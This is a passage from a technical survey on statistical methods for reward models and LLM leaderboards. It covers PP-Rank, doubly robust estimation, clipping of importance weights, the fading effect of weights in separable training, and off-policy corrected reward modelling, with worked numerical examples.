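The April 2026 policy states that the scores stay unbiased however the company sets the sampling probabilities. This is too strong, because some pairs have zero probability of being sampled. Every battle must include at least one public model, so two unreleased models are never paired, and a model that Arena retired in 2024 can't be paired with one released in 2026. For these pairs, the ranking relies on the Bradley-Terry model to infer the result from battles with shared opponents.

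### Adding a model's judgements to human labels

Human votes are often too few to separate the leading models. In October 2026, the confidence set for the top model's rank on Arena's mathematics leaderboard ran from 1 to 29. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with PP-Rank, which combines weighted human votes with predictions from a language-model judge.

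The idea is easiest to see for a single win rate. Let $f_a(x)$ be the judge's predicted chance that the first model in pair $a$ wins on prompt $x$. With full reliance on the judge, the estimate is

$$\hat p_a = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_a(\tilde x_i) \;+\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t:\,A_t=a} \frac{1}{\pi_t(a)}\big(y_t - f_a(x_t)\big),$$

where the $\tilde x_i$ are $N$ prompts without human votes, $T$ is the number of human-labelled battles and $y_t$ is the vote. Suppose the judge predicts an average win rate of 70%, but on the labelled battles people choose the first model 8 points less often than the judge predicted. The estimate is then 62%. A biased judge therefore does not bias the result, because the weighted human votes measure the bias and subtract it. An accurate judge makes the estimate more precise, since the differences between votes and predictions vary less than the votes themselves.

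PP-Rank applies the same correction to the Bradley-Terry equations and multiplies the judge's predictions by a factor chosen to minimise the variance. If the judge is useless, the factor approaches zero, leaving the ordinary weighted fit to human votes. Sargent and colleagues prove that in large samples their estimator's total variance never exceeds the ordinary fit's.

They tested it by ranking ten models on prompts from UltraFeedback, with a Skywork reward model as the simulated rater and an ensemble of ten other models as the judge. Each trial had 10,000 votes and 30,000 prompts that only the judge had assessed. They built 90% confidence intervals for the score gaps between all 45 pairs of models, then recorded how often each interval contained the true gap. The table gives the lowest of these 45 rates. PPI++, an earlier method of combining labels with predictions, does not correct for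 unequal sampling. Every sampling rule chose a pair uniformly at random 10% of the time.

| Rule for the other 90% | Votes, unweighted | Votes, weighted | PPI++ | PP-Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs among the current top five | 40% | 88% | 0% | 88% |
| Pairs with close scores | 50% | 87% | 0% | 88% |
| Arena's 2024 rule | 88% | 88% | 86% | 87% |
| More battles for leading models | 72% | 88% | 17% | 88% |

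The lowest of the 45 intervals was correct in 88% of the 1,000 trials, which is about what chance alone would give if each interval were correct 90% of the time. The unweighted methods fail badly except under Arena's 2024 rule, which in this experiment sampled almost uniformly. PP-Rank's squared error was also 30% to 36% lower than that of the weighted votes alone.

A smaller test, which aimed to certify the best of the ten models, suggests that weighting and active selection work well together. With weighted votes alone, uniform sampling succeeded in 38% of trials, and a rule that focused sampling on models still in contention succeeded in 52%. Adding the judge under the same rule raised the success rate to 74%. However, the simulated rater always gave the same pair of responses the same label. Real votes are noisier, so a judge would probably predict them less well and help less.

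A good judge also lets the developer sample expensive comparisons less often. In a fully synthetic test, Sargent and colleagues priced four models at $0.07 to $40 per million tokens and used a sampling rule that favoured the cheapest pair. PP-Rank lowered the minimum chance of picking each pair as far as it could without losing precision. This cut costs by 52.6% when the judge's predictions matched the true preference probabilities, 14.3% when the correlation between the two was 0.71, and 0.2% when the predictions were uninformative. The savings came from running expensive models less often. The number of votes stayed at 5,000, so the result shows no saving on raters.

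The judge can't fully replace random sampling. Sargent and colleagues prove that if people's votes on a pair are noisy and the chance of picking it shrinks to zero, no well-behaved estimator of its win rate can have an error that falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the total number of battles. The estimate may still improve, but more slowly. For example, if votes on the pair grow only with the square root of the total, increasing the total from 10,000 battles to a million increases the pair's votes from 100 to 1,000. The standard error then falls by a factor of about 3 instead of 10. This limit doesn't apply if the judge predicts every individual vote correctly. A judge that gives the exact probability that people prefer a response isn't enough, because the developer can't confirm that it's right without continuing to ask people.

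### Doubly robust estimation

PP-Rank relies on known propensities, which inherited datasets often lack. Doubly robust estimation offers some protection in that case because it uses two models and only one has to be correct. Statisticians developed it for missing data and medical studies, and Dudík and colleagues applied it to choices such as which advertisement to show.

Xu and colleagues use it to estimate how often a new policy $\pi$ would beat the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ that wrote the labelled responses. One approach, the direct method, trains a preference model $\hat g$ and averages its predictions over the new policy's responses. Another weights the recorded choices by $\pi/\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}$, where $\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the estimated reference policy. The doubly robust estimate starts from the direct method and adds a weighted correction for the preference model's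 errors:

$$\hat p_{\text{DR}} = \hat p_{\text{direct}} + \frac12\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)} - \frac{\pi(y_2)}{\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\right)\big(z - \hat g(y_1,y_2)\big)\right],$$

where $z$ is 1 if the rater chose $y_1$ and 0 otherwise.

Suppose every response is either short or detailed. The reference policy writes detailed responses 20% of the time and the new policy 60%. Raters prefer a detailed response to a short one 80% of the time, so the new policy would win 62% of comparisons. The table shows what each method estimates with unlimited data. The wrong preference model predicts that raters prefer the detailed response 60% of the time instead of 80%, and the wrong reference policy writes detailed responses 40% of the time instead of 20%.

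| Preference model | Reference policy | Direct | Weighted | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| Wrong | Right | 54% | 62% | 62% |
| Right | Wrong | 62% | 46% | 62% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 54% | 46% | 57% |

If the preference model and the weights are both wrong, the remaining bias depends on the product of their errors. In the last row the bias is 5 points, and halving either error would halve it. A fairly good model and fairly good weights can therefore give a very good estimate, but the method guarantees nothing if both are badly wrong. It also requires that the reference policy could have produced any output the new policy writes, so it can't correct for outputs that nucleus sampling excluded.

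Xu and colleagues tested this on film reviews, where the new policy's true win rate was known to be 68.1%. They replaced the preference model with random numbers, the reference policy with a model that had not been fine-tuned, or both. The error fell substantially with more data if either component was right, but barely fell beyond 800 comparisons if both were wrong. They also trained policies with the method. On dialogue data, with GPT-4o as the judge, the version with a Bradley-Terry preference model beat standard RLHF using the same reward model 57% of the time, and did about as well as DPO.

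Developers can use the same approach with thumbs ratings. Lin and colleagues point out that when the developer assigns texts to raters at random, the selection probabilities are known, so the estimate is unbiased even if the model that predicts ratings is wrong. A developer could therefore train that model on millions of self-selected thumbs ratings and correct its predictions using ratings of a few thousand responses shown to randomly chosen people, provided nearly all of them answer.

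## What clipping the weights gains and loses

Importance weights give the right answer on average across many samples, but a developer has only one, and a few comparisons with very large weights can largely determine the fit. Clipping replaces every weight above a chosen cap with the cap. The fitted scores then vary less from sample to sample, but they are no longer quite right on average.

### Why weights on whole responses explode

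A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its weight is the product of its tokens' probability ratios. Suppose the later policy makes each token of a 500-token response about 2% more likely than the starting policy did, an average log-ratio of 0.02. The response's weight is then $e^{500 \times 0.02} = e^{10}$, or about 22,000. A comparison's weight is the product of its two responses' weights, so two such responses give $e^{20}$, or about 485 million.

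Weights average 1 under the sampling distribution, so weights this large must be rare, and most of the others must be close to zero. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*, give the variance of a response's weight if the ratios for its $T$ tokens are independent:

$$\mathrm{Var}(w) = \prod_{t=1}^{T}(1+\chi_t^2) - 1,$$

where $\chi_t^2$ is the average squared distance between token $t$'s ratio and 1. If the ratios are typically about 10% away from 1, $\chi_t^2$ is 0.01. The variance is then 144 for one 500-token response and about 21,000 for a comparison of two. The effective sample size is roughly the number of comparisons divided by $1 + \mathrm{Var}(w)$, so 100,000 comparisons would be worth about five.

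### How a cap changes the target

Suppose a developer has 1,000 labelled comparisons, and only 10 of them are between two long responses. The later policy writes such pairs 50.5% of the time. Each long pair therefore has a weight of 0.505/0.01 = 50.5, and each of the other 990 has a weight of 0.495/0.99 = 0.5. The effective sample size is

$$\frac{(990 \times 0.5 + 10 \times 50.5)^2}{990 \times 0.5^2 + 10 \times 50.5^2} \approx 39.$$

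A cap of 10 raises this to about 284. But the long pairs' share of the loss falls from 50.5% to 100/595, or 16.8%.

The bias follows from splitting each weight $w$ into the part below the cap $c$ and the part above it:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\min(w,c)\,\ell\big] = \mathbb{E}_{t}[\ell] - \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\max(w-c,\,0)\,\ell\big].$$

The last term is the loss that clipping leaves out, and it doesn't shrink as labels accumulate. Since $w = t/s$, multiplying the clipped weight by the sampling probability gives

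$$s \times \min(t/s,\; c) = \min(t,\; c\,s).$$

Clipping therefore amounts to choosing a new target, in which no comparison counts for more than $c$ times its sampling probability (before rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1). A region the developer rarely sampled can't get much weight, however important it is.

Suppose the developer wants to know how often an existing reward model agrees with raters, and the true rates are 50% on long pairs and 80% on the rest. This makes the average agreement rate 65% under the target distribution. The table shows the expected estimate of this average at several weight caps, treating the number of long pairs as fixed at 10. The total error combines the bias and the standard error.

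| Cap | Long pairs' share | Effective sample size | Expected estimate | Standard error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 990 | 79% | 1.3 points | 14.6 points |
| 5 | 9.2% | 597 | 77% | 1.9 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 16.8% | 284 | 75% | 2.9 | 10.5 |
| 30 | 37.7% | 68 | 69% | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| None | 50.5% | 39 | 65% | 8.0 | 8.0 |

A mild cap helps slightly here, but the caps low enough to make the effective sample size look adequate do more harm than good. If the reward model were equally accurate on both kinds of pair, clipping would cause no bias and the lowest cap would be best. The developer can't easily tell whether it is, because 10 labels give the agreement rate on long pairs only to within about 16 points. Clipping makes the estimate depend less on the long pairs but adds no information about them.

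A correctly specified reward model learns the same scores from the clipped target as from the original, but a cap can undo the weights' correction if the model is misspecified. In the earlier example with three responses, weights of 0.74 and 3.33 moved C from last place to first. Any cap below 1.67 leaves the C-A pair with less than 20% of the total weight, so A stays first.

### Alternatives to a cap

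The next table shows several alternatives applied to the same 1,000 comparisons. In the last row, the developer collects the labels differently, drawing 100 of the 1,000 comparisons from the later policy.

| Method | Weight, long pair | Weight, other pair | Long pairs' share | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights | 50.5 | 0.5 | 50.5% | 39 |
| Cap of 10 | 10 | 0.5 | 16.8% | 284 |
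| Square root of the weight | 7.1 | 0.71 | 9.2% | 595 |
| Ratio to a mixture, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 8.5 | 0.53 | 14.0% | 369 |
| Discard weights above 10 | 0 | 0.5 | 0% | 990 |
| Draw 100 labels from the target | 8.5 | 0.53 | 50.5% | 220 |

Normalising the weights, by dividing them by their sum, isn't in the table because it changes neither of the last two columns. It makes estimates of an average more stable but adds a bias that disappears in large samples. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (Li, 2026) tested methods for predicting how well a rule would allocate a limited resource, such as a discount offered to a fifth of customers. On datasets with known answers, normalising reduced the typical error from 5.7% to 4.2% of the true value.

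Normalising within small training batches is riskier. If the developer divides the weights in each batch of 32 by their sum, a lone long pair can carry at most 77% of its batch's total weight, and 72% of batches contain no long pair. Averaged over batches, long pairs have 21% of the influence instead of 50.5%. Even without a cap, the bias is almost as large as with a cap of 10.

Another option is to raise the weights to a power $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, describe this as accepting some bias in exchange for robustness. Ackermann and colleagues use this kind of flattening for reward models. The target becomes proportional to $t^{\lambda}s^{1-\lambda}$, a compromise between the original target and the sampling distribution. Unlike a cap, a power changes every weight and keeps large weights distinct. A cap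 of 10 reduces weights of 100 and 10,000 to 10, whereas a square root reduces them to 10 and 100. However, a power doesn't guarantee an upper limit on the weights.

Relative weights do. They replace the sampling probability in the denominator with a mixture:

$$w_\lambda = \frac{t}{(1-\lambda)\,s + \lambda\,t} \le \frac{1}{\lambda}.$$

Kimura and Hino note that these weights are also numerically more stable. They shrink large weights and slightly raise small ones, which again biases the estimate towards the sampling distribution when all the labels came from $s$. But if a share $\lambda$ of the labels came from the target, the mixture is the true sampling distribution and the weights are exact. This is why, in the last row of the table, the long pairs' share stays at 50.5% while the effective sample size rises from 39 to 220.

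A minimum selection probability also limits the weights. If every comparison is at least a tenth as likely to be selected as it would be under the target, no weight can exceed 10. This causes no bias, but it leaves fewer labels for the active selection rule to allocate, and the developer has to set the minimum before collecting the labels. The limit also holds only for the target used to set it. Weights may still be large for a later policy that favours responses that were rare under both the old target and the selection rule.

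Per-token and length-normalised ratios come from reinforcement learning. The token-level ratio used in common algorithms corrects for the choice of the current token but not for how likely the later policy was to write the text before it. Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) instead uses the geometric mean of a response's token ratios. If the average log-ratio per token is 0.02, GSPO gives 50-token and 500-token responses the same weight of 1.02, although their true weights are 2.7 and 22,000. *VESPO* (2026) and *ReSPO* (2026) both criticise this dependence on length.

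Zhang and colleagues propose multiplying the ratios only up to the current token. They prove that this corrects each token's part of the policy gradient without bias and with less variance than the full product. This method doesn't solve the problem for comparisons, because a rater judges two complete responses and the loss has no separate term for each token.

Discarding comparisons with extreme weights introduces the largest bias. The effective sample size looks excellent only because the long pairs are gone, and those pairs held all the data's information about half of the target. *VESPO* uses a smoother version for policy training that replaces a weight $W$ with $W^{c_1}e^{c_2(1-W)}$. With $c_1 = 1$ and $c_2 = 0.1$, a weight of 10 becomes 4.1, but a weight of 50.5 becomes 0.36, less than the 0.53 that an ordinary pair would get. This may be sensible for keeping a policy's updates stable,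 but it represents a rare region poorly.

### Clipped weights in preference training

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, apply clipped weights to DPO and related methods. They call the approach IS-DAAs, and IS-DPO when the method is DPO. The aim is to imitate training on the current policy's own responses while using a fixed dataset. For a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, the loss is

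$$L = -\mathbb{E}\left[\min\!\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)\,\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)},\; c\right)\log\sigma(\Delta_\theta)\right],$$

where $\Delta_\theta$ is the score gap implied by DPO. (The paper prints "max" in its formula for the weight, but the text describes an upper limit.) Every weight starts at 1 and changes as the policy does.

The main IS-DPO experiments trained Llama-3.2-3B to summarise Reddit posts, with a larger reward model as the simulated rater and judge. When the penalty for moving away from the reference policy was weak, most other methods peaked after 30% to 40% of the data and then got worse, while IS-DPO kept improving or stayed level. The best cap on the weights, $e^{1} \approx 2.7$, gave a win rate of about 92% against the dataset's chosen summaries. On Anthropic's dialogue data, with GPT-4 as the judge, IS-DPO's win rate against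 the chosen responses was 74.0%, compared with 71.1% for ordinary DPO. On AlpacaEval 2.0, win rates against the benchmark's reference responses were 6.3% for IS-DPO, 5.8% for ordinary DPO and 6.9% for a rival method with a stronger penalty.

These results compare clipped weights with no weights. Nguyen and colleagues tried several caps but report no run with unclipped weights, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of clipping from that of weighting. They expect a very high cap would let a few comparisons dominate.

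The gains also seem unlikely to come from an accurate correction. A cap of 2.7 is far below the weights that two long responses can have, so the method mostly reduces the influence of pairs that the policy has become unlikely to write. Exact weights on samples from the reference policy should average 1, but the average ratio fell during training, which means the policy had moved probability to responses that the dataset lacked. Nguyen and colleagues compare the effect to early stopping, because fewer and fewer pairs still influence the policy. In the dialogue tests, other models had written the responses, so the reference policy's probabilities were only a substitute for the true sampling probabilities.

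*SIPO* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of image and video models, also suggests that clipped weights mainly prevent training from making a model worse. The method applies importance weights to the steps by which such a model turns noise into an image, and clips them to a narrow band around 1. The researchers trained an older image model on 700,000 preference-labelled images from stronger models, most of which it could hardly have produced itself. Ordinary preference training reduced the model's accuracy at predicting human preferences. Adding the importance weights prevented this drop but did not clearly improve accuracy.

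### Tests in advertising and allocation

The most direct tests of different caps come from outside preference labelling. In *Beyond IPS*, Malmir, Radwan and colleagues (2026) study how Meta can predict the click rate of a new advertising policy from records of an old one. They train a classifier to tell which policy chose an advertisement, turn its probabilities into weights, and use the weights to train a model that predicts clicks.

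In a simulation with known click rates, the errors with caps of 10, 20 and 100 never differed by more than 0.52 percentage points. When the policies overlapped little, these caps reduced the error by 4 to 8 points compared with no weighting. In that case, a cap of 5 was somewhat worse, and a cap of 1 removed most of the benefit. When the policies were nearly the same, a cap of 1 was best, because there was little to correct and the weights mostly added noise.

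This suggests that the exact cap matters little over a wide range, as long as it isn't too low. But the result may not carry over to preference data, because each weight here was an estimate for a single choice of advertisement, not a product over hundreds of tokens.

In Li's allocation benchmark, every action had at least a 2% chance of being chosen when the data were collected, so no weight could exceed 50, and clipping made no difference. When the minimum was lowered to 0.5%, weights could reach 200, and clipping reduced the typical error from 11.1% to 9.0%.

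A minimum doesn't guarantee accurate weighted estimates, however, because many moderately large weights can distort an estimate as much as a few enormous ones. Even with the 2% minimum, the estimates were off by more than 10% in about a third of cases when the data came from a sharply selective rule unrelated to the one under test.

### PPO clips something else

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common algorithm for training the policy against the reward model, also uses clipping, but for a different purpose. It compares the policy after some updates with the policy that wrote the current batch of responses. If $\rho$ is the ratio of their probabilities for a token, and the advantage $A$ measures how much better the result was than expected, PPO maximises

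$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big).$$

Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.2$, $A = 1$, and the token is already 1.5 times as likely as before. PPO's objective stays at 1.2 even if $\rho$ rises further, so its gradient is zero and the token has no more influence on this update. This limits how far the policy moves in one update. A data weight clipped to 1.2 would instead multiply the gradient by 1.2, which limits how much one example counts.

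Some newer policy-training algorithms clip the weights. Lambert explains that Clipped Importance Sampling Policy Optimization (CISPO) does this so that every token keeps a gradient, including rare but important ones that PPO might drop. Developers also cap weights to correct for small numerical differences between the software that generates responses and the software that trains the policy, and one open-source system sets this cap at 2. Neither use of clipping corrects the mixture of comparisons that trained the reward model.

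### Choosing and reporting a cap

A developer should begin by calculating the effective sample size from the unclipped weights, overall and for each kind of prompt or response that matters. It is also useful to check that the weights average about 1, because an average far below 1 probably means the sample lacks many of the responses that the target favours.

A high effective sample size is a good sign only if the weights are accurate. When Malmir and colleagues withheld the advertisements' features from their classifier, it could no longer distinguish the policies and gave every example nearly the same weight. The effective sample size rose from 59% to 100% of the data, but the predictions got worse. Li also found that with crude estimates of the selection probabilities, the worst cases could have the highest effective sample sizes. Even with exact probabilities, the effective sample size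 that separated good estimates from bad ones differed between datasets, so no single minimum works for all of them.

The developer should then fit the reward model with several caps, such as 3, 10 and 30, as well as once with uncapped weights and once with no weights. For each fit, they should record the effective sample size, the share of the total weight that clipping removed, and the share of the loss from each topic, response type and length range before and after clipping. In the example with long pairs, a cap of 10 removes 405 of a total weight of 1,000, or 40.5%. Long responses need particular attention because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, the spread of the log-weights grows with the square root of length, so a fixed cap affects long responses most.

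The best way to choose between the fits is to test them on a separate random sample of comparisons from the target. With 200 labels, the standard error of an agreement rate near 70% is about 3 points, which is small enough to detect a large bias. A held-out set with clipped weights is no substitute, because it favours the model that best fits the clipped target. Without fresh labels, the developer can refit the model on random resamples of the data and pick the highest cap at which the important scores are reasonably stable.

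The developer should report the results at every cap tested and explain how they calculated the weights. If the ranking of important responses changes from one cap to the next, the data probably contain too few labels for some of those responses, and collecting more labels for them would help more than choosing a better cap.

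## Do weights change what a neural reward model learns?

Importance weights make the average training loss match the target distribution, but they don't necessarily change the trained model. A small model has to accept errors on some comparisons to reduce errors on others, and the weights determine how much each error counts. A network large enough to predict every training comparison correctly doesn't face this tradeoff, so it may reach nearly the same solution whatever the weights.

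### Why the effect can fade

A dataset is separable if some setting of the model scores the chosen response above the rejected one in every comparison. The logistic loss never reaches zero on such data, because widening all the gaps always lowers it a little further. Gradient descent therefore keeps widening them for as long as training lasts. For a comparison with weight $w$ and a wide gap $\Delta$ in favour of the chosen response, the size of the gradient is about

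$$w\,\sigma(-\Delta) \approx w\,e^{-\Delta} = e^{-(\Delta - \log w)}.$$

A weight of 100 therefore has the same effect as narrowing the gap by $\log 100 \approx 4.6$, which matters a lot when gaps are around 5 but hardly at all when they are around 500.

Suppose a reward model has one coefficient for accuracy and one for warmth, both starting at zero. In one comparison, the chosen response is 1 unit more accurate, and the importance weight is 100. In another, the chosen response is 1 unit warmer, and the weight is 1. The table shows the coefficients under gradient descent with very small steps. Training time is the learning rate multiplied by the number of passes.

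| Training time | Accuracy | Warmth | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 13.8 | 9.2 | 1.5 |
| 100 million | 23.0 | 18.4 | 1.25 |

With equal weights, the ratio would be 1 throughout. If a new response is 1 unit less accurate than its rival but 1.4 units warmer, the unweighted model scores it higher than the rival, while the weighted model at first scores it lower. By a training time of 100 million, both models rank the two responses the same way.

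Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, prove that when a linear model can separate the data, gradient descent approaches the same direction whatever the weights. That direction maximizes the smallest margin for coefficients of a given norm. The remaining distance shrinks only in proportion to $1/\log t$, where $t$ is the number of steps, so the weights can matter for a very long time. If the data are not separable, the weights affect the final solution.

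The theory followed experiments by Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* They trained networks to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, with weights ranging from 256 to 1 in favour of one class to 256 to 1 in favour of the other. The weights strongly affected the early predictions. After 1,000 passes, they had no clear relation to how many test images a network called dogs. On a typical test image, 82% of the differently weighted classifiers gave the same label. Among networks with the same weights but different random starting points, the figure was 78%. (Each weighted classifier was a majority vote of nine networks, which makes agreement easier.)

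Removing examples did have a lasting effect. When Byrd and Lipton discarded part of one class, the networks predicted the other class more often, and weighting the loss did not correct this. For preference data, this suggests that which comparisons are labelled can still affect a network after it has trained long enough for the weights to stop mattering.

### Ways to preserve the effect

Early stopping is the simplest remedy, since the weights matter most before the gaps become wide. Another is L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters that stops the gaps from growing indefinitely. Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularisation restored part of the weights' effect. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training and doesn't penalise large parameters, did not. Byrd and Lipton object that these remedies make the effect of a weight depend on an unrelated setting.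 A developer who has calculated that a comparison should count ten times as much has no obvious way to choose the penalty that achieves this.

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, change the loss instead. They attribute the fading effect of weights to the loss's exponential tail, and replace it with a tail that falls more slowly, such as $1/\Delta$ for wide gaps. The gradient is then $w/\Delta^2$, so a weight changes the balance between comparisons by the same factor however wide the gaps become. In the example above, the ratio of the accuracy coefficient to the warmth coefficient would settle at $100^{1/3} \approx 4.6$ instead of falling towards 1.

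They tested this loss on images with unbalanced classes or groups, training networks until they fitted every example. Networks trained with it were up to 9% more accurate than those trained with the usual weighted loss. Raising the weights to a power above 1 helped further, which fits the cube root in the example. Early stopping improved results with both losses, and the new loss still did better on one of the two datasets.

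This remedy has a drawback for reward models that it doesn't have for image classifiers. The logistic loss makes the fitted gap equal the log-odds of raters' choices, but the new loss does not. With the version Wang and colleagues used in their experiments, a reward model trained on unlimited labels would fit a true gap of 2 as 1.7 and a true gap of 6 as about 11. The responses would keep their order, but policy training also uses the size of the gaps.

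### Noisy labels and few passes

Preference data can be separable even though raters often disagree. Most datasets have only one label per comparison, and a large network can memorise a label that most raters would reject. Noise prevents a perfect fit only if the data contain conflicting labels on comparisons that the model can't tell apart. When Byrd and Lipton reversed 5% of their training labels, the weights still had little effect in the end.

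Developers usually stop after one pass, which is a better protection for the weights' effect. At the start of training, every gap is near zero, and a comparison with a weight of 10 moves the model ten times as far as one with a weight of 1. The gaps in a finished reward model are often between 1 and 3, about the size of $\log 10 = 2.3$, so a weight of 10 still matters at the end. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases, the effect of the more extreme weights took over 100 passes to settle, while developers typically fine-tune BERT for three or four.

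The objection therefore matters little for a reward model trained in the usual way, and more for one trained with many passes over a small, specialised dataset. Even when weights do change what a model learns, the change may not be an improvement.

### When correcting the bias makes the model worse

Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning*, tested this for active selection. They first derived weights for the common case in which the developer picks examples from a fixed pool and never labels the same one twice. Dividing by the selection probability is not quite right there, because each pick changes what remains in the pool. For the $m$-th of $M$ labels from a pool of $N$, picked with probability $q_m$, their weight is

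$$v_m = 1 + \frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m} - 1\right).$$

Suppose a developer labels 1,000 of 10,000 comparisons, and the first one picked was ten times as likely to be picked as it would have been under uniform random sampling. Its simple weight is 0.1, and its corrected weight is 0.19. If the developer eventually labels the whole pool, the corrected weights all equal 1, as they should.

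These weights clearly helped linear regression, which came close to the best possible fit with few labels. For neural networks that classified images of digits and clothing, the weights removed the bias from the estimated loss and sometimes reduced its variance. But the networks trained with weights were no better than those trained without them, and often slightly worse.

Farquhar and colleagues attribute this to two errors that partly cancel. Active selection favours difficult examples, so the unweighted training loss is higher than the loss on typical examples. Overfitting lowers the training loss, because a network does better on examples it has trained on than on new ones. If selection adds 0.10 to the training loss and overfitting subtracts 0.12, the loss is only 0.02 too low. Correcting for selection alone makes it 0.12 too low. The emphasis on difficult examples acts as a crude form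 of regularisation, which a linear model with little tendency to overfit doesn't need.

The networks in the main experiments had about 80,000 parameters and no pretraining, so the result may not carry over to reward models. The explanation suggests that weights should help most when the model overfits little and active selection has greatly over-represented rare examples. Farquhar and colleagues also recommend using the weights to evaluate a finished model, where overfitting to the labelled examples is no longer a problem.

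### Off-policy corrected reward modelling

Ackermann and colleagues apply importance weights to the drift between the policy that wrote the labelled responses and the policy that training produces. Let $\theta^\circ$ be the reward model that best fits raters' choices on the first policy's responses, and $\theta^*$ the one that best fits them on the responses of a later policy $\pi^i$. By definition,

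$$L^{\pi^i}(\theta^\circ) \ge L^{\pi^i}(\theta^*).$$

If the model is misspecified, the two sides generally differ, however many labels the developer has on the first policy's responses. The policy is then optimised for a reward that is inaccurate for the responses it now generates. Its reward score keeps rising while the quality of its responses levels off or falls, which researchers call overoptimisation.

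The proposed correction, off-policy corrected reward modelling (OCRM), refits the reward model to the original labels. It multiplies each comparison's loss by the ratio of the later policy's probability of writing the two responses to the first policy's. If no weight exceeds $W$ and no single loss exceeds $C$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the refitted model $\tilde\theta$ satisfies

$$L^{\pi^i}(\tilde\theta) - L^{\pi^i}(\theta^*) \le 4W\,\mathfrak{R}_N + W C\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}},$$

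where $N$ is the number of labels and $\mathfrak{R}_N$ measures how easily the model can fit random noise. Both terms normally shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so ten times the maximum weight requires 100 times the labels for the same guarantee.

Ackermann and colleagues had 278,496 comparisons. If scores lie between −2 and 2, $C$ is about 4.0, and with $\delta = 0.05$ the last term is $0.021\,W$. When $W$ exceeds about 34, this term alone is larger than 0.69, the loss of a model that gives every response the same score. Ratios for whole responses can be many orders of magnitude larger than 34, so the bound gives no useful guarantee for them.

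Collecting new labels avoids this problem. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) derives a bound that depends on the reward model's training error and on how well the labelled data cover the current policy's responses. More labels of any relevant kind can reduce the training error, and labelling responses close to those of the current policy improves coverage.

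In principle, OCRM should refit the reward model after every policy update. That would be far too slow, so the practical version works in rounds:

1. Train the reward model on the labelled comparisons, with all weights equal in the first round.
2. Train the policy with PPO on 100,000 generated responses.
3. Calculate how likely the new policy is to write each labelled response, and refit the reward model with the resulting weights.
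4. Make the new policy the reference for the KL penalty, reset PPO's optimiser and its value function (the network that predicts rewards), and return to step 2.

The idea worked with full-strength weights in a two-dimensional toy problem. The reward model had only four hidden units, too few to represent the true reward everywhere. Its accuracy fell as the policy moved, and ordinary PPO stalled. Refitting with the weights made the model more accurate near the current policy, and the policy came close to the optimum after three rounds.

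The language-model experiments used Reddit summaries from the TL;DR dataset. A larger reward model simulated the rater, always choosing the response it scored higher, and also judged the trained policies against reference summaries. With Pythia 1B, a small open model, the average win rate over three runs rose from 62.9% with PPO to 71.4% with two rounds of OCRM and 73.6% with three. Three rounds raised the win rate from 80.5% to 89.6% with a Qwen model, and from 64.9% to 79.8% with a larger Pythia model. On short chatbot prompts, the gains were only about 3 points.

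The improvement doesn't depend on that judge. When GPT-4.1 nano supplied both the labels and the verdicts, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. Three rounds took 653 minutes on eight GPUs, compared with 549 for PPO.

### Did the weights cause the improvement?

The weighting in these experiments was extremely weak. To limit the variance of the weights, Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of $e^{100}$ into 1.1. The main runs also used relative weights, which limit the ratio to 10 before the power is applied, so no comparison could have a weight above 1.0023. Weights could fall further below 1, but even a ratio of $e^{-100}$ gave a weight of about 0.9.

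Differences of this size barely change the mixture of comparisons. In the earlier example with three responses, the rarest pair made up 10% of the labels and needed more than 20% of the total weight to reverse the ranking. Multiplying its weight by 1.1 would raise its share of the weight to 10.9%.

OCRM also changes other parts of training, and some of those changes had clear effects on their own. The table shows one run of each version with Pythia 1B on the summaries.

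| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with resets of the optimiser and value function | 60.0% |
| PPO with a new KL reference | 67.5% |
| OCRM, two rounds | 68.6% |
| OCRM, three rounds | 71.7% |

Moving the KL reference accounts for 7.9 points of the improvement without any change to the reward model. Ackermann and colleagues note that a concurrent method, ProRL, resets the reference policy in the same way. The full method adds another 1.1 points with two rounds or 4.2 with three. In the main experiments, repeated runs of the same method had standard deviations of 1.7 to 2.9 points, so comparing single runs can't establish the 1.1-point gain and gives only weak evidence for the 4.2-point gain.

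Even a real difference might not come from the weights. Refitting produces a new reward model, whose mistakes may differ from those the policy has already learned to exploit, so refitting could help even if every weight were 1. No experiment in the paper refits the reward model with equal weights.

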